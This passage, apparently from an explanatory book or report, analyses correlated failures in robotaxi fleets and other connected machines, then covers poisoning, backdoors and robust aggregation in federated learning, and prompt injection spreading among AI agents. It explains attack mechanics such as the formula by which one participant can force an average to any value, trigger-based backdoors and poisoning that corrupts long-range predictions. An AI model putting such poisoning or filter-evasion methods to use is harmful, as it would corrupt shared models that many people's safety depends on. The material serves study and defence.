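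The recall over construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles, all of them again defective. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen events. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. So at most 0.34% of the recalled cars took part in the listed events. Waymo mentions other events without giving a number, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

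Twelve of the thirteen events fell on two days. Cars with a shared fault fail at the same moment only when a trigger reaches many of them together. Roadworks can do this when several taxis use the same road on the same night. Thousands of cars elsewhere had the same fault and drove normally. A citywide flood would have been a much broader trigger than one flooded road in San Antonio.

This also means that ρ depends on conditions as well as on the software. The same model can have a correlation close to zero on an ordinary day and a high one during a storm, so a figure measured over ordinary days may be far too low for a storm.

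### The San Francisco blackout

The trigger in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was a power outage that covered a large part of the city. According to KTVU's *PG&E*, the power company's outside investigators found that condensation and dirt at a substation had let electricity flow across an insulating board. This started a fire that left about 130,000 customers without power.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Around 3 p.m. the company began to call cars back, because its own depots had lost power. Around 5 p.m. the cars' requests for human confirmation at dark signals rose far above their usual level, and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. It gave no reason why the surge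 came five hours after the first failures. (Night was falling at about that time, which may or may not have mattered.)

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., so the 1,500 stalled robotaxis in the county's account can't all have been different cars. Waymo counted 1,593 stops, almost two per car. The regulator defines a stop as a halt of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which is consistent with the 63 cases in which people had to fetch a car. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 or more crossings that day went ahead without a two-minute wait.

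The trouble was in the queue, because a service with a fixed staff absorbs a rise in demand almost unnoticed only until it reaches capacity. Beyond that, the waits keep growing until demand falls. In an invented example, 70 helpers each take 30 seconds over a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 130 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and in less than five minutes a new request has to wait two minutes for an answer, which is long enough to count as a stop.

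According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for police and firefighters. In one case, the city waited almost an hour for a response. Axios reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile phone networks. That could have cut some cars off from their helpers, though Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests.

The cars reacted as their designers intended, without a software fault in the usual sense, but together they overloaded a service they shared. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, Waymo said it had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was now adapting it to the size of the fleet. Confirmation requests from only fifty cars would put little load on the service. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said in the same report that operators need backup remote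 operations for catastrophic failures.

Besides sending the cars information about power cuts, Waymo has added an alarm that goes off when questions about dark signals suddenly increase.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The cause of the other large stoppage is much less clear. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on main roads in Wuhan. Zhang (2026) reports in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. Some cars stopped on elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing, and other traffic drove around them.

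One passenger's screen displayed a message that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive within five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Others were stuck in the middle lane of a ring road, afraid to open the door. Local media reported that the longest waits were nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

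Police said more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times reports that Baidu's fleet there has hundreds of cars, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports more than 1,000. If the larger figure is right, about a tenth of the fleet stopped. If 1,000 cars each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping in a given hour, one would stop on average, and 100 would almost never stop in the same hour. You can therefore be confident that the stops had a common cause without knowing what it was.

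In a preliminary finding, police blamed a "system failure" without explaining it and said that the investigation was continuing. A Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), claims without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100 and mentions several rear-end collisions, which are compatible with the police's report of no injuries.

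If the commentary is right, the Wuhan failure partly resembles the one in San Francisco, since a shared service failed and all the cars reacted by the same rule. But the San Francisco office was overloaded and slow to answer, while the Wuhan cars would have lost their connection, which more helpers could not have fixed. If "system failure" instead meant a mistake in the driving software, the Wuhan failure would belong with the flood and construction recalls. Either explanation has to account for the cars that kept going. Perhaps only part of the fleet lost contact, or many cars were parked at the time.

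Stopping when contact is lost is a sensible rule for one car on a quiet street but much less sensible for a hundred cars on ring roads.

### The CrowdStrike update

A fleet of machines can fail together even if none of them learns. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon program. The file relied on 21 pieces of input, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When the program tried to use the missing one, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed by then, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

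The mismatch had been in the program since February, but it had caused no harm because earlier files had not made Falcon check the last piece of input. Waymo's cars also carried a shared fault for months before it did any harm. But a Waymo car had to encounter a flood or a closed lane to trigger its fault, whereas CrowdStrike sent the trigger to every Windows computer that was online and running the affected version. This is why a rare kind of mistake could hit millions of machines in little more than an hour.

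Learning makes such a fault harder to pin down. CrowdStrike's engineers could point to the missing input and explain exactly why the program crashed. Waymo was less specific in its recall report on construction zones, writing that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. A learned model has no single line of code where an engineer can find the mistake, and after retraining the model, the engineer has to run tests to learn which situations the change fixed.

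### Would different models fail separately?

A monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, and one pest can ruin all of it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan asked whether a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in random order, each taking the top remaining candidate on its list.

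Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions on how the rankings go wrong, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had relied on humans. A second human judges the remaining candidates afresh, while a second use of the algorithm repeats the same errors. If the algorithm is accurate enough, however, sharing it is better for everyone.

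The theorem doesn't apply directly to taxis, which don't compete for one best candidate, though the incentive may. An operator that picks the most accurate driving model on the market gets the full benefit of its accuracy, but if rivals pick the same model, the city suffers much of the harm when all their cars stop together.

Recent measurements suggest that using different models reduces shared failures less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors. More worryingly, so did large and accurate models from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues had found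 a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Liwei Jiang and colleagues later reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different models also give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, which shows similarity but not shared error, because such requests have no wrong answers.

A second model is less useful as a check on the first when their errors are correlated. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time (p = 0.1). If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time, so the second model catches 90% of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the probability that both are wrong rises to p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, and the second model catches only 45% of the first one's errors.

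All these measurements concern language models, which learn from much the same text. Driving models from two companies learn from different cars with different sensors, so their errors may have less in common. This needs testing, because both companies' cars also encounter the same floods and unusual roadworks.

### A floor on extreme loss

A larger fleet of machines normally has a steadier record, because independent failures average out. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that the worst outcomes do not average out when the machines share a model. They study AI agents in finance, which are programs that take actions such as making payments. Their measure of extreme loss is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. They find that when agents share a model, expected shortfall cannot fall below a certain level,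 however large the fleet grows.

A simplified version for taxis shows why. Suppose that in any hour a common shock occurs with probability q and stops a share s of the fleet. Take the worst fraction α of all hours, where α is at least as large as q. If every shock falls within these hours, shocks make up q/α of them, so the average share of cars stopped in them is at least

(q / α) × s

This expression doesn't depend on the fleet's size N. With q = 0.001, s = 0.5 and α = 0.01, an average of at least 5% of the fleet is stopped in the worst 1% of hours. That is 15 cars in a fleet of 300 and 15,000 in a fleet of 300,000.

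The simple version depends on three strong assumptions: the shock reaches the same share of machines in a fleet of any size, it is no rarer in a large fleet than in a small one, and each stopped car counts as the same loss whatever the fleet's size. Nagaraj and Lee similarly treat a bad update as a trigger that reaches the whole fleet at a time set from outside the model. Their argument that only prevention works against irreversible harm also assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. They describe fitting the theory to real data as the central open problem.

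The conclusion follows largely from the assumptions, since a shock that always stops half the fleet will stop half of a fleet twice the size. The result is still a useful warning against adding identical machines and counting them as backups for each other, which is a natural mistake.

These assumptions could overstate or understate the risk. A large fleet may discover faults sooner because it drives more miles, which would make big shocks rarer. An operator that sends an update to a few cars first may keep s small. But a large fleet is also a more attractive target. Nagaraj and Lee find that the floor rises with fleet size if an attacker's gains grow with the fleet while the cost of the attack stays the same.

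### Identical machines that were never connected

Machines can share a fault without being connected. If 3,000 robots left the factory with the same learned policy and no radio, they would all misjudge the same kind of staircase. They could even fail at the same time. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players froze around the world because their clock code went into an endless loop on the last day of a leap year. The date triggered the fault in all of them, without any update or message.

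So part of what people blame on connection really comes from copying, and cutting the radios would not remove it.

Live connection makes machines with the same model more likely to fail together because it gives them more shared triggers. A fleet that depends on one cloud service can stop whenever that service does, and a fleet that takes updates can fail on the day of any bad update. Unconnected robots with the same flaw would mostly fail one at a time, over years, as each met a staircase that triggered it, unless the trigger was something like a calendar date that affected them all at once.

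Connecting machines also exposes them to new faults quickly and repeatedly. An unconnected machine risks getting a bad release only once, at the factory. Suppose a connected fleet gets 26 releases a year, and each has a one-in-500 chance of containing a fault that stops most of the fleet. The chance of at least one such fault is then about 5% a year. The same connection also delivers fixes, and most releases presumably remove more faults than they add.

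Connecting machines also keeps them alike, because each update makes them the same again. Unconnected products come to differ over time, as the maker changes the software for new batches and leaves the old ones alone. If a maker changes it once a year, four years of sales leave four versions in use, and a fault in the newest version affects only about a quarter of the machines. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered driving systems produced between March 2022 and May 2026. All of them had the defect, so four years of production had left none of the variety that might have protected some of the cars. The flood recall covered two generations of the system.

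### A shared fix for a shared fault

This sameness can also make repair easier, since Waymo could restrict every recalled car on the day of the flood. That is a strong advantage when a fault is rarely triggered. The harm before a fix is roughly the number of cars, multiplied by how often each meets the trigger and by the time the operator needs to respond. If 3,000 cars each meet a dangerous flood once in 10,000 hours, an operator that responds within a day limits the harm to about seven encounters. CrowdStrike responded in 78 minutes, but by then most of the harm had happened. Technicians had to repair many computers by hand, because a machine that crashes while starting up may not be able to download the fix.

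Quick fixes also often restrict what the machines do without repairing the fault. Waymo's same-day change for floods kept cars away from certain roads in certain weather, and the company was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report. Weeks after that change, in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

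Waymo issued a software repair for the construction-zone fault. It took its cars off freeways in May, began installing the new software on 16 June and had it in every driverless car by 29 June. In November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV said that this and another freeway incident came after Waymo had taken corrective action, and it banned the cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Gunn (2026) reports in *Feds investigate Waymo recall after continued school bus violations* that the school-bus recall has followed a similar course. The November cars may have met a kind of roadworks that the June software didn't cover. If so, the repair worked for the roadworks it covered, but every car in the fleet still had the same fault with the kind it didn't.

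A shared restriction also does harm, because it withdraws the service everywhere at once. A city that depended on driverless cars would lose all of them, even if the fault had stopped only some. After the November incidents, Waymo suspended freeway trips in other states as well. ifeng reports that the service in Wuhan was still suspended after more than three months, and that most of the cars stood under covers in remote car parks.

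### Human drivers make correlated mistakes too

Human drivers also fail together, so the independent fleet in the table is a poor picture of human traffic. People drive on the same icy mornings and drink on the same holidays, and many follow the same navigation app into the same side street. During the blackout, San Francisco's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home, and Waymo describes the streets as already disorderly when its cars began to wait. The fair comparison is therefore between two positive correlations, one for human drivers and one for machines, and nobody seems to have measured either for blackouts or floods.

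There are still reasons to expect the number to be higher for a fleet than for human drivers. When a traffic light loses power, one person edges forward, another waves the others through and a third turns round, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Bad weather can make thousands of people drive worse at once, but cars in a fleet may also all wait for an answer from the same office, and a single file could make them all stop within the hour.

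A fleet may also fail less often on average than human drivers, in which case whether it is safer depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 3,000 human drivers each fail independently with probability 0.001 in a given hour, while the cars in a fleet of the same size fail at half that rate, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two cars' failures. The fleet averages 1.5 failures an hour instead of 3, but with a standard deviation of about 6.8 instead of 1.7. If each failure injures one person regardless of what the other cars do, the fleet is better because it injures half as many people. If the harm comes from blocking ambulances, the fleet may be worse, because one stopped car on an otherwise clear street may do almost no harm, while forty in the same district may close every route to the hospital.

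## How one machine's bad data can corrupt the shared model

The shared faults described so far began in the operator's software or in a service that every car used. With pooled learning, a fault can also begin in one machine, because training on its bad data can change the model that all the others run. Corrupting a learned model by feeding bad data or bad updates into its training is called poisoning.

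### General degradation and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. A fleet of delivery robots might begin to drop parcels of every kind. This does harm, but the operator has a good chance of noticing when the success rate falls in the next test. The operator can then restore the earlier weights.

A backdoor is harder to find. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose. A taxi with a backdoor might recognise every stop sign except those with a certain sticker. A test on 10,000 signs would reveal the fault only if some of them happened to have the sticker.

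Poisoning can also target one kind of case, such as all school buses, without using a trigger. A test with enough school buses would reveal that.

### Corruption without an attacker

Bad data are often accidental. A car whose distance sensor reads 10% short will contribute slightly wrong following distances every day. In the 96-robot study, an operator could have put a failed attempt into the shared store of successes with one wrong mark.

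*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware and unreliable communication among the causes of bad updates. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) adds software bugs and biases in a machine's local data. Engineers call arbitrary misbehaviour of this kind, accidental or deliberate, a Byzantine failure.

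Accidental errors can do less harm than attacks because they can cancel out. If fifty sensors read too high and fifty read too low, their errors mostly cancel in an average, whereas an attacker pushes the average in one direction. But accidental errors don't cancel if a whole batch of sensors has the same fault.

### Why a plain average is fragile

Suppose ten robots each report how far one weight should move. Nine report 1, and the tenth, which has a broken sensor, reports 101. The mean is (9 × 1 + 101) / 10 = 11, but the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is still 1.

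An attacker can be more precise than a broken sensor. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single faulty participant can move a plain average to any value. The proof takes one line of algebra. If N machines count equally and the attacker wants the mean to be U, the attacker's machine reports

N × U − (the sum of the other reports)

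To get a mean of 5 from the ten robots, the attacker's robot reports 50 − 9 = 41, and to get −3 it reports −39. The proof also covers weighted averages, including the one in federated averaging, as long as the attacker's machine has some weight. If the centre accepts each machine's own count of its examples without checking it, the attacker can gain more weight by inflating its count. The attacker has to know the other reports to make the average exactly U, but it can push the average far off without knowing them by reporting a large enough number.

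A cap on the size of each report limits the damage in any one round. If the cap is 2, the false report can raise the mean only to 1.1. But training takes many rounds, and small shifts in the same direction may add up. Yin and colleagues found that a small number of machines could do significant damage even with moderate values, which are hard to detect.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

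An aggregation rule is the formula that combines the machines' reports into one update. Researchers have proposed many rules that are more robust than the mean. To compare three of them, suppose five robots report 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 101. The mean of these reports is about 21.

The centre finds the median by sorting the reports and taking the middle one, 1.1. The median would still be 1.1 if the last report were a million.

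To compute a trimmed mean, the centre sorts the reports, removes a fixed fraction from each end and averages the rest. Removing one report from each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average about 1.17. This method uses more of the honest reports than the median does, but somebody has to choose how many to remove. If one end has more false reports than the number removed there, some of them will stay in the average.

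A real update changes a very large number of weights, and both of these rules treat each weight separately. The resulting model may combine values that no single robot used together. An update can also be harmful as a whole even if each of its values looks ordinary.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead. It assumes that at most f of the N machines are faulty:

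1. The centre measures the squared distance between each update and every other update.
2. For each update, it adds up the distances to the N − f − 2 nearest others. This sum is the update's score.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest score.

With five robots and f = 1, each report's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest reports. The report of 1.0 has a score of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The reports of 1.1, 0.8 and 1.4 have scores of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.25, and the report of 101 has a score of about 19,900. The centre adopts 1.0, which has the lowest score.

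Each report's score must leave out the distances to the reports farthest from it. If the score included every distance, two attackers could work together. One could drag the centre of the reports far away, and the other could report exactly that centre, which would then have the lowest score.

Krum adopts one machine's update and discards the rest, although a variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. Both versions require the operator to specify the maximum number of malicious machines in advance, according to *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), but an operator rarely knows this number.

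Even the best rule can't recover the full benefit of pooling. Suppose a fleet has N machines with d examples each, and a fraction α of the machines is corrupt. Yin and colleagues proved that, leaving out constants, the error in what the fleet learns cannot be smaller than about

(α + 1/√N) / √d

For a single honest machine, the equivalent figure is 1/√d. Enlarging the fleet shrinks 1/√N but doesn't change α. If 1% of the machines are corrupt, going from 3,000 machines to 300,000 reduces the bracket from about 0.028 to 0.012, but it can't fall below 0.01 however large the fleet gets. The proof covers problems that are mathematically much simpler than training a driving model, so the numbers are only a guide. But it shows why a small share of bad machines matters more as a fleet grows.

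### The honest majority

All three rules require that fewer than half of the machines are corrupt. If six of the ten robots report 101, the median is 101 too. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), the best possible rule tolerates any number of corrupt machines below half. The original Krum tolerates slightly fewer because it requires 2f + 2 < N, where f of the N machines are corrupt. Among ten machines, it tolerates three corrupt ones, while the median tolerates four.

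The limit exists because an operator can't tell from the reports alone which group is honest. An operator with other evidence can sometimes do better. *FedGuard* (2025) describes methods that check the updates against data the operator trusts, which can work even when most machines are malicious.

Errors that are not reasonably independent can corrupt a fleet's shared model even without an attacker. If most cars install a faulty release that mislabels flooded roads as dry, most reports will be wrong in the same way, and a robust rule would treat the few cars with older, correct software as the outliers. This common-cause failure affects what the fleet learns as well as how it drives.

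### When good data look like an attack

Robust rules have a serious drawback for a fleet, because correct but unusual experience can look much like poisoning. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates come from the same statistical distribution, which is roughly true when a data centre assigns examples at random but not when the updates come from cars in different cities.

In the earlier fleet of 2,900 taxis in a dry city and 100 in a snowy one, the plain average gave a following distance of 2.1 seconds, although the best distance in snow was 6. The median gives exactly 2, the dry city's best distance, and so does a trimmed mean that removes 5% from each end, because the snowy city's taxis make up only 3.3% of the fleet. Krum would select one dry-city taxi's update. All three rules therefore remove the small influence that the snowy city's taxis had on the shared model.

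Rare events are an even harder case. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, probably at most one would have a once-in-a-million-kilometres event to report in a given training round. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists the signs that different filters check for, including abnormal values, distance from the other updates and a break with a machine's own history. An update from a car that has just encountered its first overturned lorry could show all of these signs. That update is more useful to the fleet than another thousand reports of ordinary traffic, but a filter may well discard it.

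An operator that collects recordings can ask a person to look at the strange ones. With federated learning this is much harder, because the centre receives only changes to weights, which don't show whether the car met a flood or had a broken camera. Trusted data may not help much either, since the operator's own collection probably contains few floods. (Safety messages between cars raise a similar problem. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, warns that aggressive filtering could suppress a real emergency alert.)

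### Vehicles learning alone and together

Whether connecting machines makes poisoning worse depends partly on whose errors one counts. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) compares vehicles that learn alone with vehicles that learn together. It simulates a network of 100 vehicles, 94 of which have data. The vehicles exchange short radio messages giving their position, speed and acceleration, and each vehicle's model has to tell ordinary messages from malicious ones that try to flood the network. Each vehicle averages its model's weights with those of its neighbours over 201 rounds, without a central computer.

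The poisoning changed labels in the training data from "malicious" to "benign". Demir and colleagues measured the miss rate, the share of malicious messages that the model classified as benign. A vehicle learning alone missed 23% of these messages with clean labels, 54% when each malicious label had a 50% chance of being changed, and 100% when all of them were changed.

The table shows the average miss rates when the vehicles learned together. The ranges cover two ways of choosing which vehicles to attack. The last column shows the estimated average if all 94 vehicles had learned alone, assuming they all performed like the single vehicle in the study.

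| Vehicles attacked | Malicious labels changed | Miss rate, learning together | Estimated miss rate, learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | half | 46–48% | 31% |
| 25 | all | 54–56% | 44% |
| 47 | half | 51–58% | 39% |
| 47 | all | 70% | 62% |
| 70 | half | 65–69% | 46% |
| 70 | all | 84–86% | 80% |

Connection helped an attacked vehicle in every case when all its labels were changed, because the vehicle would have missed everything on its own. When half its labels were changed, connection helped if 25 vehicles were under attack, made little difference at 47 and hurt at 70. Connection appears to have hurt a vehicle that nobody attacked in every case, since the average miss rate was at least twice the 23% of a vehicle learning alone from clean labels.

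Demir and colleagues conclude that learning together makes the network more resilient, which is fair if resilience means how many vehicles an attacker must corrupt to fool a given one. But averaged over all the vehicles, the estimates suggest that learning together made the network less resilient, because pooling spread the damage to vehicles with clean data. These estimates are rough because the single vehicle may not have been typical. Demir and colleagues also report no result for learning together without an attack, so pooling itself may have caused some of the extra misses.

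The backdoor results have the same pattern. A vehicle that learned alone, with the trigger in a tenth of its training data, missed 94% of malicious messages that carried the trigger. It missed only 26% of those without the trigger, about the same as before the attack. When the vehicles learned together, the average miss rate on messages with the trigger was little more than 20% with ten vehicles corrupted, and it took seventy corrupted vehicles to reach 90%.

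Filtering helped, although it also removed good data. In one setting, a method that grouped similar messages found 78% of the poisoned examples but wrongly flagged 27% of the genuinely benign ones. Removing everything it flagged still improved detection.

### Highway driving and traffic lights

A simulation of highway driving produced much larger effects. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained software to control the acceleration of cars travelling with one vehicle in front and another behind. They tested it in over 50,000 scenarios. Software that trained alone avoided a collision in 89% of them, and ten agents that pooled their learning avoided one in all of them. When two of the ten were malicious and the centre used a plain average, the success rate fell to between 8% and 15% under each of eight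 attacks, far below the rate for software that trained alone.

The median and the trimmed mean each restored a 100% success rate under four of the eight attacks, and Krum did so under three. When these rules failed, the success rate was 15% or less, and all three failed under two of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues designed their own filter, which achieved a 100% success rate under every attack. However, the filter depends on a setting for how far an update may differ from the others. When they made this setting very strict, the filter discarded so many honest updates that the success rate under attack fell below 24%.

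Most attacks did much less damage in a test on traffic lights. Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, trained 20 simulated vehicles to recognise red, green and yellow lights, and made five of them adversarial. With plain averaging, accuracy was 99.7% without an attack and about 98% or higher under six of seven attacks, but the seventh cut it to 51%. Using Krum instead protected the model against that attack, though accuracy fell to 84% under another designed specifically against Krum.

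Both studies tested the Min-Max attack against plain averaging of the machines' updates. Under attack, the traffic-light model was still 98% accurate, but the driving model avoided collisions in only 13% of the highway scenarios. One likely reason is that recognising a light is a single decision, while driving is a long series of decisions in which each error changes the situation the car faces next. Zhang and colleagues also note that agents learning by trial and error produce more varied updates, which makes a false one harder to detect.

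### Predictions that go wrong only later

Some newer driving systems use a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop for different actions the car might take. A planner compares the predictions and chooses an action. *FedWM-Guard* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) describes an attack on such models called imagination poisoning. Compromised vehicles send updates that leave the predictions for the next moment almost unchanged but corrupt those for several steps ahead, either in general or only when a trigger appears.

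A small error can grow quickly when each prediction builds on the last. Suppose a cyclist's predicted position is wrong by 2 centimetres after one step, and the error grows by 30% with each further step. After twenty steps it is nearly 3 metres, enough to put the cyclist in a different lane. A test that checked only one step ahead would show an error of only 2 centimetres, so the model would pass.

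Common filters would probably miss this too, because they check the numbers in an update, not the updated model's predictions. Liu and Papadimitratos propose running each updated model on hidden test scenes and checking its longer predictions. On the road, the car would compare its earlier predictions with what happened, and a separate controller would take over if the predictions kept being wrong.

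The paper is a short poster with a plan for experiments but no results yet, so it shows only that the attack is conceivable. It also leaves open how to avoid rejecting honest vehicles that report rare dangers.

### How realistic are these attacks?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that laboratory studies substantially overstate the danger. They question several common assumptions:

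- that 20% to 50% of the participants are malicious;
- that the attackers take part in every round, or in rounds they choose;
- that the attackers can see the honest participants' updates;
- that the attackers can greatly enlarge their own updates without anybody noticing;
- that all participants have similar data, equally fast computers and reliable connections;
- that success in the last round of training is a good measure of an attack.

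Their own tests used 100 participants, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious. The participants differed in their data, computing speed and connections. In each round, the centre picked ten at random and used plain federated averaging without any filter. The six datasets contained images, text and tables, and none were about vehicles.

Under the usual laboratory conditions, several backdoors worked almost every time on many datasets. Under the more realistic conditions, the results varied widely. On one set of tabular data, one attack stayed effective while three others became much weaker. On another, an attack succeeded only when malicious participants made up a certain share of the total, and it then damaged the model's ordinary accuracy so badly that an operator would have noticed. Adding attackers did not always make an attack more effective. Several backdoors still worked well on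 images and text, so Chen and colleagues regard the threat as real but much less uniform than earlier studies implied. They left out their results on general degradation because these were incomplete.

This criticism applies strongly to the vehicle studies. When Demir and colleagues tested changed labels, they attacked at least 27% of the vehicles that had data, although some of their backdoor tests involved far fewer. Zhang and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the system, including every honest update. In the traffic-light test, only one attack defeated plain averaging. It relied on enlarging the malicious updates, and it halved the accuracy, which would be easy to notice.

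Chen and colleagues' own reasoning is open to objection in places. They calculate that an attack lasting five rounds has a 0.001% chance of happening if the centre picks 10% of the participants each time, but this is the chance that one particular participant is picked five times in a row. If ten of the 100 participants are malicious, the chance that every one of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%. The doubt about the number of attackers may also apply less to fleets than to phones. Breaking into a tenth of a varied set of devices is hard, but identical cars share their security flaws, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into many.

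Neither these vehicle studies nor Chen and colleagues report a confirmed attack on the learning of a deployed fleet. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because they ran experiments and did not search incident records, and a successful backdoor would leave ordinary test results normal. Deployed systems also may not be well protected. Only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues surveyed listed a robust rule such as Krum.

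The doubts about attackers also don't apply to accidents. A faulty batch of sensors can corrupt the shared model without anyone knowing the other cars' updates or planning to avoid detection, and it may be present in every round of training.

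## How harmful code and instructions spread from device to device

The effects of poisoned training reach other machines only when the machines next combine their models or the operator sends out a new version. Harmful code can also pass directly from one machine to another while both are running, as a computer virus does. Harmful instructions can spread the same way because some machines now run language models, which may follow a command in a message or an image.

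### Telling spread from a common cause

In a spreading failure, one machine's failure causes the next, whereas in a common-cause failure, several machines fail for the same reason even if they don't affect each other. Isolating the first few machines to fail therefore protects the rest from a spreading failure, but not from a bad update that is being sent to all of them.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has two routes by which harmful instructions could reach many agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how agents join it from OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, each agent fetches the same file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows it. If somebody tampered with that file, it would be a common cause of harm across the agents. The agents also read each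 other's posts, so a harmful instruction in a post could spread from agent to agent. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a report that found 506 prompt injection attacks (texts written to make a language model follow an attacker's commands) on the site, but that count doesn't show whether any of them spread.

Timing helps to show whether bad instructions are spreading from agent to agent or have a common cause. Spread starts slowly and accelerates, while a common cause tends to produce a sudden jump or a steady rise. Suppose 10,000 agents each check a tampered file every 30 minutes, at evenly staggered times. A third of them have the bad instructions after 10 minutes, two-thirds after 20 and all of them after 30. If the instructions instead start in one agent and the number of infected agents doubles every 10 minutes, only 8 agents have them after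 half an hour, and about 500 after an hour and a half.

Timing can mislead, though. If an operator sends a faulty update to 10 cars, then 100, then 1,000, the number of failures rises much like cases in an epidemic. And if the logs record only the hour, a very fast infection looks like a set of failures with a common cause.

To tell whether a failure is spreading between machines, investigators need to know which machines were in contact, and when. If it is spreading, nearly every newly affected machine should have been in contact with an earlier one shortly before, and machines with the same software but no such contact should mostly keep working normally. This pattern isn't conclusive, because robots that meet each other often work in the same building and share its Wi-Fi, which could also cause the failures. A stronger test is to cut contact between machines at half the sites, leave shared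 sources such as the Wi-Fi in place, and see whether new failures become less common at those sites.

### The contagion threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes while all the others can still catch the infection. In the simplest model,

R = c × p × d

where c is the number of contacts per day, p is the chance of transmission at each contact and d is the number of days for which a machine stays infectious.

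Suppose an infected delivery robot meets 10 others a day and has a 5% chance of infecting each, so it causes an average of 0.5 new infections a day. If its operator cleans it after one day, R is 0.5 and the infection dies out. A hundred infected robots infect about 50 more, those infect about 25, and the total settles near 200. If cleaning takes four days, R is 2, and a hundred infected robots infect about 200 more, those infect about 400, and those infect about 800.

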